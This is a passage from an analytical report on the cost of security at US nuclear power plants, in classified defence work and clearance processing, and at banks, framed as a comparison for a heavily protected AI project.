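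The guards are there mainly to stop sabotage, because attackers could not quickly make a bomb from ordinary reactor fuel but could melt it and release radiation by destroying enough cooling equipment. The defence therefore centres on "target sets". A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel.

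### How owners came to pay for an armed force

The NRC acted first through orders, which it can impose without the usual public rulemaking. In February 2002 it ordered every operating plant to strengthen its defences. The changes the NRC lists include more barriers, vehicle checks further from the buildings and tighter control over who enters. In January 2003 it toughened the checks on people with unescorted access. In April 2003 three more orders limited guards' working hours, raised training standards and replaced the design basis threat for reactors.

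The details of that threat are secret. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, describes the attackers as a "well-trained and dedicated paramilitary force" with automatic weapons and explosives. Slides by Perkins (2019), also from the institute, also include vehicle bombs on land or water and a cyberattack. Congress told the NRC in 2005 to reconsider the threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, attackers in the 2007 revision can split into several teams and enter from several points.

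In March 2009 the NRC turned most of these demands into a permanent rule. Every plant must have at least ten armed responders available at all times, where the old rule had allowed as few as five. A plant may need more than ten, because its owner must also show that the force can defeat the design basis threat. Other officers search vehicles, patrol and watch the fence.

### Testing the guards with mock attacks

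The NRC has staged mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, since 1991. In the 1990s it tested each plant about once every eight years, and the attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants. The 2005 law requires a test at least every three years.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how a test works. Inspectors walk the site, count the defenders and play out attacks on a model of the plant. With help from US special forces, they then write scenarios aimed at any weak points they found. A mock attacking team tries to reach a target set and simulate destroying it, using electronic equipment instead of live fire. The plant keeps its normal guards on duty and fields a second force for the exercise. This takes a lot of extra labour and lets the defenders know an attack is coming.

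In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel factory. The guards succeeded in 30 and failed in two. In the remaining one, the attackers destroyed only part of a target set. There have been eight failures since 2018, never more than two in a year. The NRC classed all eight as findings of very low security significance, which seems generous for simulated attacks that the guards did not stop. But the exercises test known weak points, and owners have to correct the problems found, so the failure rate is not the chance that a real attack would succeed. No armed team has attacked an American commercial reactor, so the exercises are the best available evidence of whether the protection would stop a real attack.

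Plants do worse at protecting their computers. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, although nearly all the findings were minor. The NRC began routine cyber inspections only in 2022 and expects fewer findings as the plants' programs mature.

### What the industry spent

The figures for the years just after 2001 come from the industry. A Nuclear Energy Institute press release on SecurityInfoWatch reports more than $1 billion in extra spending in the first few years, compared with hundreds of millions in all the years before the attacks. NEI Nuclear Notes (2013), the institute's blog, reports that the total had passed $2 billion by 2013. By the industry's count, plants added about 3,000 officers to a force of roughly 5,000, which raised the average per site from about 78 to 125 across the 64 sites of the time.

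The $2 billion probably leaves out much of the new guards' pay, even though the institute lists hiring them as part of the investment. Even at $60,000 a year each, 3,000 officers would cost $1.8 billion over ten years, leaving only $200 million for fences, sensors and towers.

More recent figures come from two federal laboratories, Idaho and Sandia:

| What counts as security | Compared with | Share |
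|---|---|---|
| Guard force | Plant workforce | Nearly 20% at several plants |
| Everyone whose work relates to physical security | On-site staff | 20–30% |
| Physical security cost | Operating and maintenance cost | About 10% |
| Physical security cost | Total cost of generating power | About 7% |

The first and last rows come from *Physical Security*, a list of reports from the LWRS Program, a federal program that helps existing reactors stay in business. Yadav (2026), an Idaho researcher, was still using the 20% figure in July 2026. The wider staff count comes from Osborn's *DOE-NE LWRS Integrated Program Plan*. *Current Challenges, Constraints and Recommendations for Reducing Cost of Physical Security* (Yadav, Prescott and colleagues, 2019) gives the 10% figure and puts operating and maintenance cost at about 70% of a plant's operating expenditure. Since 10% of 70% is 7%, the two cost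 shares agree, but they may be the same estimate expressed in two ways.

These figures are not independent of the industry either. The 20% came from conversations with utilities and others in the field, and the program exists partly to make security cheaper. Owners asking for lighter rules have a reason to stress the cost of the current ones. The shares also leave out cybersecurity and whatever the police, the FBI and the intelligence agencies spend on protecting reactors.

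Even so, guards make up a far larger share of the staff at power plants than in the nuclear weapons complex, where there are 3.7 guards for every 100 people they protect. The share is larger because a power plant has only a few hundred other employees, while a weapons site has thousands.

The added security seems to have had little effect on output. American reactors ran at roughly 90% of capacity around 2001 and have generally done as well or better since. When an engineer spends 20 minutes in a search line, the lost time adds to the cost of maintenance, but the reactor makes almost as much electricity as it would have otherwise. A research project can't expect the same, because its output depends on how much its people get done.

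### The guard bill at one plant

To see how the cost builds up, suppose a plant has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and 25 posts that need someone day and night. Ten are for the armed responders, and the rest are for gates, patrols, observation posts and alarm stations.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hours in a year for each post, in two 12-hour shifts a day | 8,760 |
| Hours one officer can cover (2,080 paid hours, less 330 for leave and training) | 1,750 |
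| Officers needed for each post | 5 |
| Officers needed for 25 posts | 125 |
| Payroll at $100,000 each, including benefits | $12.5 million a year |
| All physical security, if labour is half the cost | $25 million a year |
| Electricity produced at 90% of capacity | 7.9 million megawatt-hours |
| Security cost per megawatt-hour | $3.17 |

The number of posts and the pay are guesses, but 125 officers matches the industry average after 2001. The LWRS Program's list puts labour's share at half. If the plant has 500 other employees, officers make up 20% of its staff. With 78 officers, the average before the attacks, they would make up 13%. The 47 extra officers add $4.7 million a year to the payroll, or about 60 cents per megawatt-hour.

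Very little of this depends on the reactor's size. A smaller plant still has a fence, gates and alarm stations, and under the 2009 rule it needs the same ten responders to face the same assumed attackers. The next table uses an assumed cost of $28 per megawatt-hour for everything except security. With security included, the 1,000-megawatt plant's total is about $31 per megawatt-hour, close to the averages the Nuclear Energy Institute has published in recent years. A second reactor on the same site adds five posts.

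| Plant | Security cost per year | Cost per megawatt-hour | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 300-megawatt reactor | $25 million | $10.57 | 27% |
| One 1,000-megawatt reactor | $25 million | $3.17 | 10% |
| Two 1,000-megawatt reactors | $30 million | $1.90 | 6% |

Most American sites have at least two reactors, so it makes sense that the national estimate of 7% is nearer the bottom row. The top row explains why companies planning small reactors worry about the cost of guards. Cipiti, Le Blanc and Hatch (2024), in *Securing the advanced reactor fleet*, warn that small reactors could be too expensive to run if they are protected the way today's plants are.

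Security costs continue after a plant closes. A 2018 estimate for dismantling Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant in California, included $561 million for security, though the plant would no longer have electricity to sell.

### Where the owner's duty ends

A 1967 regulation excuses plant owners from protecting a reactor against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The question had come up over a planned reactor in Florida, near Cuba. Defence against another country's forces is the federal government's job. The reactor figures therefore don't include the cost of stopping a state, which is the attacker a frontier AI company has most reason to fear.

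Responsibility for defending plants against terrorists is divided between their operators and the government. In 2003 the NRC described its new design basis threat as the largest that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to fight. The police, the FBI or the military are responsible for anything larger. The NRC left attacks by airliners out of the 2007 version on the grounds that other federal agencies protect the country's airspace.

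Critics say this makes the assumed attacker too weak. Campaigners petitioned the NRC to make plants prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in the September 2001 attacks, but it refused. GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC had changed its staff's draft of the assumed threat after industry objections. GAO said this made it look as if the agency had considered what plants could afford to defend against, not only what terrorists might do. The Department of Energy faced similar suspicions about the threat it assumed for weapons sites.

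The NRC has a fair point that a private company should not have to maintain an army. But its limit only determines who pays. It does not make a larger attack less likely, and the government's forces have to arrive before the attackers finish. *Security by Design Light Water Small Modular Reactor* (2026), a Sandia study, modelled a small reactor that relied on responders from outside. The analysts had expected this to need fewer people than an on-site force, but it needed more, because the attackers were already inside and could hold good positions against anyone who came.

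### Attempts to cut the cost

Many plants were short of money even before the latest push for cheaper security. Yadav and colleagues cite a study in which 63 of 79 plants lost money in 2016. Pay is such a large part of the cost of security that most of the proposals to reduce that cost aim to replace people.

One idea is a remotely operated gun, which an officer aims by camera from a protected room. In the worked example, removing one post saves the cost of five officers, or $500,000 a year, so a $2 million system that replaced one post would pay for itself in four years. The owner would still need people to operate the gun and would have to protect the link to it from hackers.

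The laboratories also use simulations to look for guard posts a plant could do without. They combine a model of the gunfight with a model of the reactor to see whether the core would melt after attackers destroyed a given set of equipment. If staff could bring in portable pumps in time, for example, the guards might not need to defend every installed pump. Stronger barriers can also reduce the need for posts, because they delay attackers and give responders longer to reach them. Some plants also want to stop posting a guard wherever a camera or sensor breaks. Yadav found that these postings took more than 2,000 hours a year at one plant, which is little more than one officer's work.

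Designers of new reactors may be able to save much more. The NRC approved work on alternative rules for these reactors in 2018 and proposed a version in 2024. In March 2026 it finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors that includes more flexible security requirements. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would go further. It would exempt a plant from most of the physical security rule if the owner could show that the assumed attackers couldn't cause a release above the dose limits, even if no guards or operators intervened. The plant would still have to meet the applicable rules on cybersecurity and background checks. A 300-megawatt plant that qualified could avoid much of the $10.57 in the table.

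The June proposal would also loosen the rules for existing plants. It would drop the ten-responder minimum and let plants count on police for part of their armed response. Plants would need the NRC's advance approval to rely on outside forces alone. They would run two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year.

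The NRC is reducing its role in testing too. In April 2026 it voted to overhaul security inspections, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the new program will use about half the resources of the old one. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, plants will run the force-on-force exercises themselves. The NRC will only observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Owners know their plants well and may find weaknesses that inspectors would miss, but they have less reason to look hard for weaknesses that are expensive to fix. Before the break-in at Y-12, federal officials thought highly of that site partly because of its contractors' self-assessments.

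NRC chairman Ho Nieh defended the June proposal in a press release, arguing that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the aim "simply to save reactor owners money" and objects to relying on local police. The Sandia result supports the group's objection, at least for plants that would depend entirely on outside help. In July the NRC gave the public more time to comment. The rule was apparently still pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) reported that the agency finished its first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order at that time, but that change was on a different subject.

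The NRC expects the June proposal to save about $45 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. That averages a little over $800,000 for each of roughly 54 sites, about what eight officers cost in the worked example. Part of the saving comes from changes to drug testing and other rules. If every site gave up ten posts and relied on the police, the industry would save about $270 million a year in pay alone, so the NRC seems to expect most existing plants to keep nearly all their guards. If owners cut as deeply as the critics fear, the savings will be several times the official estimate.

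## Classified information, defence contractors and security clearances

Defence contractors mainly have to protect information from spies, whereas owners of nuclear power plants mainly have to protect equipment from attackers. The government usually pays for the contractors' security through contract prices. From 1995 to 2017, the US government's Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) published yearly estimates of what the government and its contractors spent on protecting classified information. These estimates give a rough direct security share for American defence as a whole. The government also records how long people wait for security clearances, which makes it possible to calculate one part of the slowdown.

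### What ISOO counted

ISOO asked each agency to sort its spending into common categories. The table shows the government's spending in billions of dollars, with the smallest categories combined. The figures come from ISOO's 2012 report and its *2017 Report to the President*.

| Category | 2005 | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting classified computer systems | 3.64 | 4.03 | 6.59 |
| Management, inspections and planning | 1.21 | 1.73 | 5.45 |
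| Physical security, such as guards and secure rooms | 1.04 | 1.69 | 2.63 |
| Personnel security, mainly clearances | 1.15 | 1.38 | 2.14 |
| Training | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Marking, storing and tracking secrets | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Declassification | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Searches for listening devices, and other | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Total | 7.66 | 9.77 | 18.39 |

Computers are the largest expense in every year shown, whereas guards are the largest at nuclear weapons sites. Spending on physical security grew fastest just after the September 2001 attacks, from $217 million that year to more than $1 billion in 2005. According to ISOO, agencies were hiring guards and building sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), rooms or buildings that meet government standards for handling the most restricted intelligence.

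Marking, storing and tracking secrets took only 2% of the money in 2017. That share looks small compared with a Soviet secret police office where a third of the management files were for tracking secrets. The difference is partly due to how ISOO treated part-time work. In the instructions for its cost form, *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates*, ISOO told agencies to include a resource only if it spent at least 51% of its time on classification-related work. If 1,000 engineers each spent 5% of their week logging documents and escorting visitors, they would do the work of 50 full-time security staff, but none of that work would be recorded on the form.

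However, the totals include some ordinary security that agencies would have needed anyway. Reported spending on classified computer systems fell by $1.61 billion between 2011 and 2012, mostly because agencies got better at excluding their unclassified systems. The government's total fell by less than that over the same period.

The near-doubling after 2012 is also uncertain. Management, inspections and planning account for 43% of the increase, and that category is vague enough that agencies may have counted different things in it from year to year. ISOO complained in 2017 that nobody could audit or reconstruct the agencies' submissions.

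### The contractors' part

The estimate for contractors is much weaker. Companies record security costs in different ways, so ISOO could not ask them for the same categories. Instead, the Defense Security Service, a Pentagon agency, collected figures from companies that volunteered. It sampled four types of facility, which differed in the complexity of their security requirements, and produced an estimate for the whole industry.

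The industry estimates came from small samples of volunteers and were erratic. ISOO's *1997 Annual Report* describes a "dramatic" 73% fall in one year, from $2.6 billion to $693 million. The estimate then doubled to $1.4 billion the year after. Actual spending presumably did not change that much. In 2005 the estimate rose by 85%, and the Defense Department could not explain why because its method did not collect explanations.

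The next table compares the estimates with defence spending. The fourth column divides the combined total by federal spending on national defence, which was $495 billion, $551 billion, $678 billion and $599 billion in these years. The last column divides the contractors' part by the Pentagon's contract commitments, which were roughly $270 billion, $330 billion, $360 billion and $320 billion.

| Year | Government ($ billion) | Contractors ($ billion) | Total as share of defence spending | Contractors' part as share of contracts |
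|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 2007 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 2012 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 2017 | 18.4 | 1.5 | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Both shares are approximate. The first is too high because it includes costs reported by about 40 agencies, some of which have little to do with defence.

The contractors' share looks small mostly because it is measured against all the Pentagon's contracts. Many of these are for things like fuel, food and health care, which involve few secrets. The Joint Security Commission found that direct security costs were 1 to 3% of operating costs in ordinary classified programs. If that range still held in 2012, the $1.19 billion that contractors spent would have protected between $40 billion and $119 billion of classified work, or 11 to 33% of all contract spending. That share seems plausible, so the two sets of figures don't conflict.

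The government also pays some of the contractors' security costs directly. ISOO's personnel category covers clearances for contractor employees as well as officials, so a company's accounts may not include the cost of investigating its staff.

### What the intelligence agencies left out

The CIA has kept its estimate secret since agencies first reported these costs in 1994. *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs* (Aftergood, 2009) notes that the other intelligence agencies were part of the public totals until 2005 but began withholding their figures in 2006. These agencies include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. The totals for 2005 and 2007 therefore cover different agencies, and spending probably grew faster between those years than the table shows.

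In 2012 ISOO revealed that including the intelligence agencies would raise the government's total spending on protecting classified information by about 20%, or roughly $2 billion. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the intelligence budget request for fiscal year 2013. Gellman and Miller (2013), in *Revealed*, put the request at $52.6 billion, 2.4% below the 2012 budget, so the 2012 budget was about $53.9 billion. The intelligence agencies therefore spent about 3.6% of their budget on protecting classified information. This is higher than the share for defence as a whole, as one would expect of agencies where nearly everything is secret.

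ISOO's form left out counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. This was one of five main missions in the leaked budget, and the Washington Post's breakdown put it at $3.8 billion, or about 7% of the total. Adding that to the 3.6% gives nearly 11%. This is best treated as an upper estimate, because American counterintelligence protects the whole country and the intelligence agencies would need only part of it to protect themselves.

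This spending did not stop Snowden. The same budget included plans to focus on protecting classified networks and to review "high-risk, high-gain applicants and contractors", meaning young computer specialists much like him. As that effort began, he was copying thousands of documents at an NSA site in Hawaii. The NSA had trained him to get around network security, and like the spies at Los Alamos, he had permission to be there. An agency that hires people for such skills can't easily protect itself by keeping them out.

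ISOO's chapter on costs does not mention the intelligence agencies, so the 2017 total of $18.39 billion may or may not include them. If it does, part of the increase since 2012 comes from counting more agencies. If it does not, and their costs still added 20% to the total, the government-wide figure was about $22 billion.

### Why the figures stopped

The 2017 estimate seems to have been the last that ISOO published. Its next annual report was 12 pages long, down from 69, and gave no costs. ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, blamed the difficulty of collecting and analysing the data, according to *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, which campaigns for access to government records.

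Bradley had doubted the figures for some time. He told a reporter in 2018 that he didn't know whether the CIA was counting "the guards at the gate" as a cost of classification, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system*. He wanted agencies to list these costs in their budget requests, so that officials would have to plan for the spending instead of estimating it afterwards.

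ISOO began redesigning its data collection in 2018 and planned to introduce a new questionnaire in 2020. Because of the pandemic, Bradley (2020), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) Annual Reporting Requirements*, postponed the questionnaire by a year and told agencies they did not have to submit the cost form. The regulation that requires ISOO to collect cost estimates is still in force (eCFR, *Agency annual reporting requirements*). ISOO had good reason to distrust its cost totals, but they still showed roughly how large the spending was, and nobody seems to have replaced them.

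### Programs with stricter secrecy

Averages across the whole defence budget hide the programs that most resemble a heavily protected AI project. A special access program is a classified program with stricter controls than ordinary secret or top secret work. The government acknowledges some of these programs and denies or conceals others. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission gave ranges for what different kinds of program spent on security. The last column of the table shows how long a 24-month project would take on a fixed budget, given those ranges, if security cost money but did not slow the work itself.

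| Type of program | Security as share of operating costs | Length of a 24-month project (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5–1% | 24.1–24.2 |
| Classified, existence acknowledged | 1–3% | 24.2–24.7 |
| Existence not acknowledged | 3–10% | 24.7–26.7 |
| Highest estimate, from one program manager | 40% | 40.0 |

An unclassified program already spends up to 1% on locks and guards, so ordinary classification adds at most about 2.5 percentage points. Hiding a program's existence can add considerably more. Moving from the middle of the second range to the middle of the third would raise a $1 billion program's security spending from $20 million to $65 million.

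The 40% figure deserves little weight. The commission treated it mainly as support for a widespread belief that these programs spend far too much. But it is not absurd for a small program, because secure rooms and guards cost much the same whether a program employs 50 people or 500. Small nuclear reactors have a similar problem. A program that hides its existence may also need its own cover arrangements, such as the detour one contractor's staff had to take on the way to Boston.

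The commission could say even less about these programs than about others because its staff left them out of their review of the Defense Department's budget. The commission thought the government could save money by making agencies accept each other's clearances and approved facilities. At the time, physical security rules for special access programs varied from one facility to the next, so some of the extra spending probably went to duplication that added no protection.

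### Certifying contractors' computers

A newer program shows what it costs to check that contractors follow security rules. Defence companies also hold sensitive information that is not classified, such as technical drawings of weapon parts. The Pentagon has long set 110 security requirements for companies with such information, but it mostly relied on the companies' own statements that they met them. Its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently follow the rules.

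The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) set up a system to check them. It has three levels:

| Level | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The company, every year |
| 2 | 110 | The company or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same 110 plus 24 more | A government team, every three years |

A company can pass Level 2 provisionally with 80% of the maximum score if the rules allow it to postpone the missing items. It then has 180 days to fix them.

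GAO's *Department of Defense* (2024) puts the official cost of certification at $4.0 billion or $4.2 billion a year, depending on the discount rate (how much less a future dollar counts than a present one). The estimate hardly changed from the proposed rule, which DefenseScoop, a news site, had reported would cost contractors about $4 billion a year, averaged over 20 years. Certification would cost about 0.9% of the roughly $450 billion a year that the Pentagon now spends on contracts.

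This figure mostly leaves out the cost of the security itself. Levels 1 and 2 add no new security requirements, and the department assumed that contractors were already paying to meet the existing ones. A company that had ignored the rules now has to pay for both the assessment and the overdue work. A critic of the rule argued in SecurityInfoWatch's *Department of Defense CMMC 2.0 final rule published* that the department had underestimated the cost of assessments and should have let companies recover what they spend on compliance.

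Certification for unclassified information would cost nearly three times ISOO's last estimate of contractors' total spending on protecting classified information, which was $1.49 billion. One reason is that far more companies hold unclassified information. The department expects 8,350 medium and large companies to need an outside assessment for Level 2, and many others will have to assess themselves. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that ISOO's estimate was too low.

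The $4 billion is a long-run average, so it does not describe spending in 2026. KPMG's *DoD Final Rule on CMMC Contract Requirements* reports that the Pentagon began adding the requirement to contracts on 10 November 2025 and planned to phase it in over three years. The Pentagon expected only 135 outside assessments in the first year but 4,452 in the fourth. The main test of the prediction is still to come, and it is too early to know whether certified companies lose less information to foreign hackers.

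### Waiting for a clearance

In 1981 GAO tried to work out what clearance delays cost. GAO's *Faster Processing Of DOD Personnel Security Clearances Could Avoid Millions In Losses* (1981) started from an industry study, which had found that a contractor lost about $31 a day for each employee who could not do classified work. Adjusted for inflation, that was $43. GAO then counted the working days beyond the Pentagon's own time limits:

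| | Top secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait (days) | 220 | 103 |
| Pentagon's time limit (days) | 90 | 30 |
| Working days beyond the limit | 92 | 53 |
| Loss per clearance | $3,956 | $2,279 |
| Contractor requests expected in 1982 | 25,850 | 105,000 |
| Total loss | $102 million | $239 million |

GAO added about $580 million for the Pentagon's own civilian and military staff, bringing the total to $920 million, or 0.4% of the $226 billion defence budget planned for 1982. The staff estimate is the weaker part because GAO applied industry figures to people whose work may have been quite different. The whole calculation also depends on one study that was already four years old.

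However, GAO counted only the delay beyond the official limits. An employee who waits 90 days for a top secret clearance has still lost 90 days because of security. Counting the whole wait raises the contractors' loss from $342 million to about $510 million.

Shortening the wait would have been cheap. The investigating agency thought that 880 more staff, at $12.5 million a year, could cut the total time for a top secret clearance to about 90 days. This would have recovered only part of the contractors' $920 million loss, because 70% of it came from secret clearances, which were mostly held up by a backlog of fingerprint checks at the FBI. But the contractors' top secret delays alone were costing eight times as much as the extra staff. The agency would have paid for the staff while the savings went to other budgets, which may explain why the delays lasted so long.

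Security clearance delays lasted for decades. In 1999, GAO found that half of the 530 investigations it examined had taken at least 204 days. The Washington Times (2004) reported a backlog of up to 270,000 cases and waits of 400 to 500 days. Waits at the Pentagon were much shorter for a while. Government Executive's *Defense personnel security clearance information is incomplete, GAO says* (2009) reports an average of 124 days for the Pentagon's military and civilian staff in 2008, but that average covers only the fastest 90% of cases. Nearly 40% of all cases took more than four months.

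Contractors now wait about as long for a top secret clearance as they did in 1981, and longer for a secret one. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), from the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, reports 227 days for top secret and 156 for secret in the last quarter of 2025, again counting only the fastest 90% of cases. Later in 2026 the government began reporting the average for all cases, which ClearanceJobs gives as 243 days for top secret.

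Officials can correctly cite lower numbers that cover only the investigation, which is one stage of the process. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* shows that top secret investigations fell from 157 days to 60. Of the 243-day average, the investigation takes 97 days and adjudication, when an official decides whether to grant the clearance, takes 126. The government could therefore cut the wait substantially by deciding faster, without making investigations less thorough.

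Averages for the whole government are lower than those for contractors. Jones gives 205 days for top secret clearances in the last quarter of 2025 in *DCSA Processing Times*, and either 104 or 92 days for secret ones, because officials revised the figure for secret clearances without explanation. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) notes that these averages include a very large number of military recruits. The underlying data may also be poor. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, cites a December 2025 GAO review that found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20%.

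The recent improvement may not last. Pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

### What the wait does to output

Suppose a new employee waits six months for a clearance, does half as much useful work as normal during that time, and stays for three years. The wait costs three months of output out of 36, or about 8%. More generally, if the wait lasts *w* months, the employee's productivity while waiting is *q*, and the stay lasts *T* months, the share of output lost is

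*w*(1 − *q*) / *T*

The government measures *w*, but *q* is a guess and varies a great deal between jobs. An accountant may hardly notice the wait, while a weapons designer may have nothing to do.

| Wait | Productivity while waiting | Length of stay | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 3 years | 8.3% |
| 8 months (243 days) | 50% | 3 years | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 0% | 3 years | 16.7% |
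| 6 months | 50% | 5 years | 5.0% |
| 1.5 months | 50% | 3 years | 2.1% |

If everyone in a program arrives without a clearance, even the 5% loss is larger than the 1 to 3% that ordinary classified programs spent directly on security. The loss falls in proportion to the share of new employees who already have clearances, so if half of them do, the 8.3% becomes about 4%.

Employers pay more for people who already have clearances, and this premium is itself a cost of security. It also provides a rough check on the guess about productivity. The Washington Times reported that the backlog in 2004 had raised the salaries of cleared workers by 15%, which adds up to 45% of a year's pay over a three-year stay. An employer would lose the same amount on an employee who waited 400 to 500 days for a clearance if the employee's output fell by about 33 to 41% during the wait. So employers behaved as if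 waiting employees lost somewhat less than half of their output. The comparison is crude, because a cleared worker often has useful experience too, and a contractor may need cleared staff to win a contract at all.

A fast-growing program loses more of its output because a larger share of its staff is new. If a program doubles its workforce every year and nobody leaves, 29% of its employees at any moment have joined in the past six months. With a six-month wait at half productivity, the program loses nearly 15% of its output. A program can also lose more than the formula predicts if the person waiting has a skill everyone else needs. ISOO reported in 2017 that the backlog was stopping work on some contracts and that companies could not find enough people with the right clearances.

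The usual way to reduce the loss is to let people start work before their investigation is finished. In 1980 the government gave about 9,600 contractor employees interim clearances, up from 6,100 two years earlier. It did not know how many of these it later revoked because of what the full investigation found. GAO thought the practice increased the risk to national security. General Groves had made the same trade-off when he put speed ahead of clearance checks.

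About 80% of people going through government vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. By the end of fiscal year 2028, the government wants to reach that decision within 45 days for most people in the highest-risk positions. If everyone could do half of their job during those 45 days and all of it afterwards, the loss would be about 2% (last row of the table). But people allowed to start work are not always allowed to see secret information, so someone who starts after 45 days and still can't read the files they need will lose more.

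## Banks and payment networks

Banks are the usual private-sector comparison for a company that expects attacks from capable hackers. Criminals constantly attack them for money, and governments have attacked them too. American Banker reported that 19% of the attacks IBM monitored in 2018 targeted finance. Banks also have to keep operating while they defend themselves. Los Alamos could stop most of its work for weeks in 2004, but a bank that did so would lose its customers. An AI company that sells access to its models faces much the same constraint.

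Most published figures for banks cover only cybersecurity. They leave out guards, vaults and armoured vans, so they are lower than a full direct security share would be.

### What the surveys found

The best-known figures come from surveys of financial companies' security chiefs by the consulting firm Deloitte and FS-ISAC, an industry group whose members share warnings about cyberattacks. Deloitte and FS-ISAC's *Pursuing cybersecurity maturity at financial institutions* reports the 2019 results, and Deloitte's *Reshaping the cybersecurity landscape* (2020) reports the 2020 results.

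| Average cybersecurity spending | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of IT budget | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| Share of revenue | 0.34% | 0.48% |
| Per employee | $2,337 | $2,691 |
| Companies in the survey | 97 | 53 |

The increase may not be real, because different companies may have answered each time. The averages are also unstable. Among clearinghouses, exchanges and payment processors, security spending fell from 15.2% of IT budgets to 8.2%, while spending per employee rose by a fifth. Only nine such companies took part in 2019, and seven in 2020.

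In the 2019 survey, the companies rated as having the most mature security programs did not necessarily spend more than average. This finding is hard to rely on because eight in ten of the companies that gave a maturity rating had rated themselves.

Later surveys provide more information about the direction of spending than its level. Deloitte (2023) found that security budgets had shrunk relative to revenue in banking and insurance. iTnews' *Banks reinforce defences* describes a survey of around 240 banks by the rating agency Moody's, which found that security's share of the IT budget had risen in every region since 2019. Both findings can be true because a bank's revenue can grow faster than its IT budget, as it often does when interest rates rise.

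Beard (2025), in *Moody’s finds banks increase cyber defense investments in response to growing threats*, reports that a growing share of banks spend more than 10% of their technology budgets on cybersecurity. In PwC's *Global Digital Trust Insights*, which draws on answers from 828 financial services leaders, 76% of organizations planned to increase their cyber budgets in 2026. Neither result is an average, but "about 10% of the IT budget, perhaps a little more" still seems a fair summary.

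### One budget, several shares

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, spends a share of its money on security that varies widely with the choice of denominator. In a letter to shareholders quoted by SecureWorld, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, put security spending at "nearly $600 million a year". SecurityWeek's *With $600 Million Cybersecurity Budget, JPMorgan Chief Endorses AI and Cloud* gives the bank's revenue for the same year, 2018, as $111.5 billion. Its technology budget that year was about $10.8 billion, and its operating expenses were about $63.4 billion.

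| Denominator | Amount | Security share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology budget | $10.8 billion | 5.6% |
| Operating expenses | $63.4 billion | 0.9% |
| Revenue | $111.5 billion | 0.5% |

Of the three figures, the share of operating expenses is the closest to a direct security share. Spending that share on security would add only about a week to a 24-month project with a fixed budget, if the security measures did not also slow the work.

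JPMorgan's security spending was about half the survey average as a share of its technology budget, but well above average as a share of revenue. This is because JPMorgan spent nearly 10% of its revenue on technology, whereas the 2019 averages imply about 3% for the companies in the survey. An AI company spends a far larger share of its money on computing than any bank does, so the usual 10% of the IT budget would be a very poor guide to what it should spend on security.

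JPMorgan's cybersecurity spending per employee was about $2,340, almost exactly the survey average. Two press estimates were higher because they multiplied the bank's headcount by the top of the survey's range instead of the average. American Banker estimated that JPMorgan would spend about $750 million, and Bloomberg's *Financial Firms’ Cybersecurity Spending Jumps 15%, Survey Finds* later put the figure at about $850 million.

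Dimon also wrote that more than 3,000 employees, about 1.2% of the bank's 256,000 staff, worked on security "in some way". If they all did so full time, the $600 million would come to $200,000 each, most of which would go to pay. But many of them probably had other duties too. Dimon added that the bank spends a lot of time and effort on protection in the ordinary course of business, which the $600 million doesn't include.

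The bank is now much larger. EMARKETER's *Dimon frames AI as a core strategic priority for JPMorgan* puts its technology spending at $18 billion in 2025, and Dimon (2026) reports revenue of $185.6 billion. If security still took the same share of either as in 2018, it would cost about $1 billion a year. At 10% of technology spending, it would cost $1.8 billion. The lower figure is plausible, since Bank of America's chief executive said in 2021 that his bank was already spending more than $1 billion a year on security.

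### Iran's attacks on bank websites, 2012 to 2013

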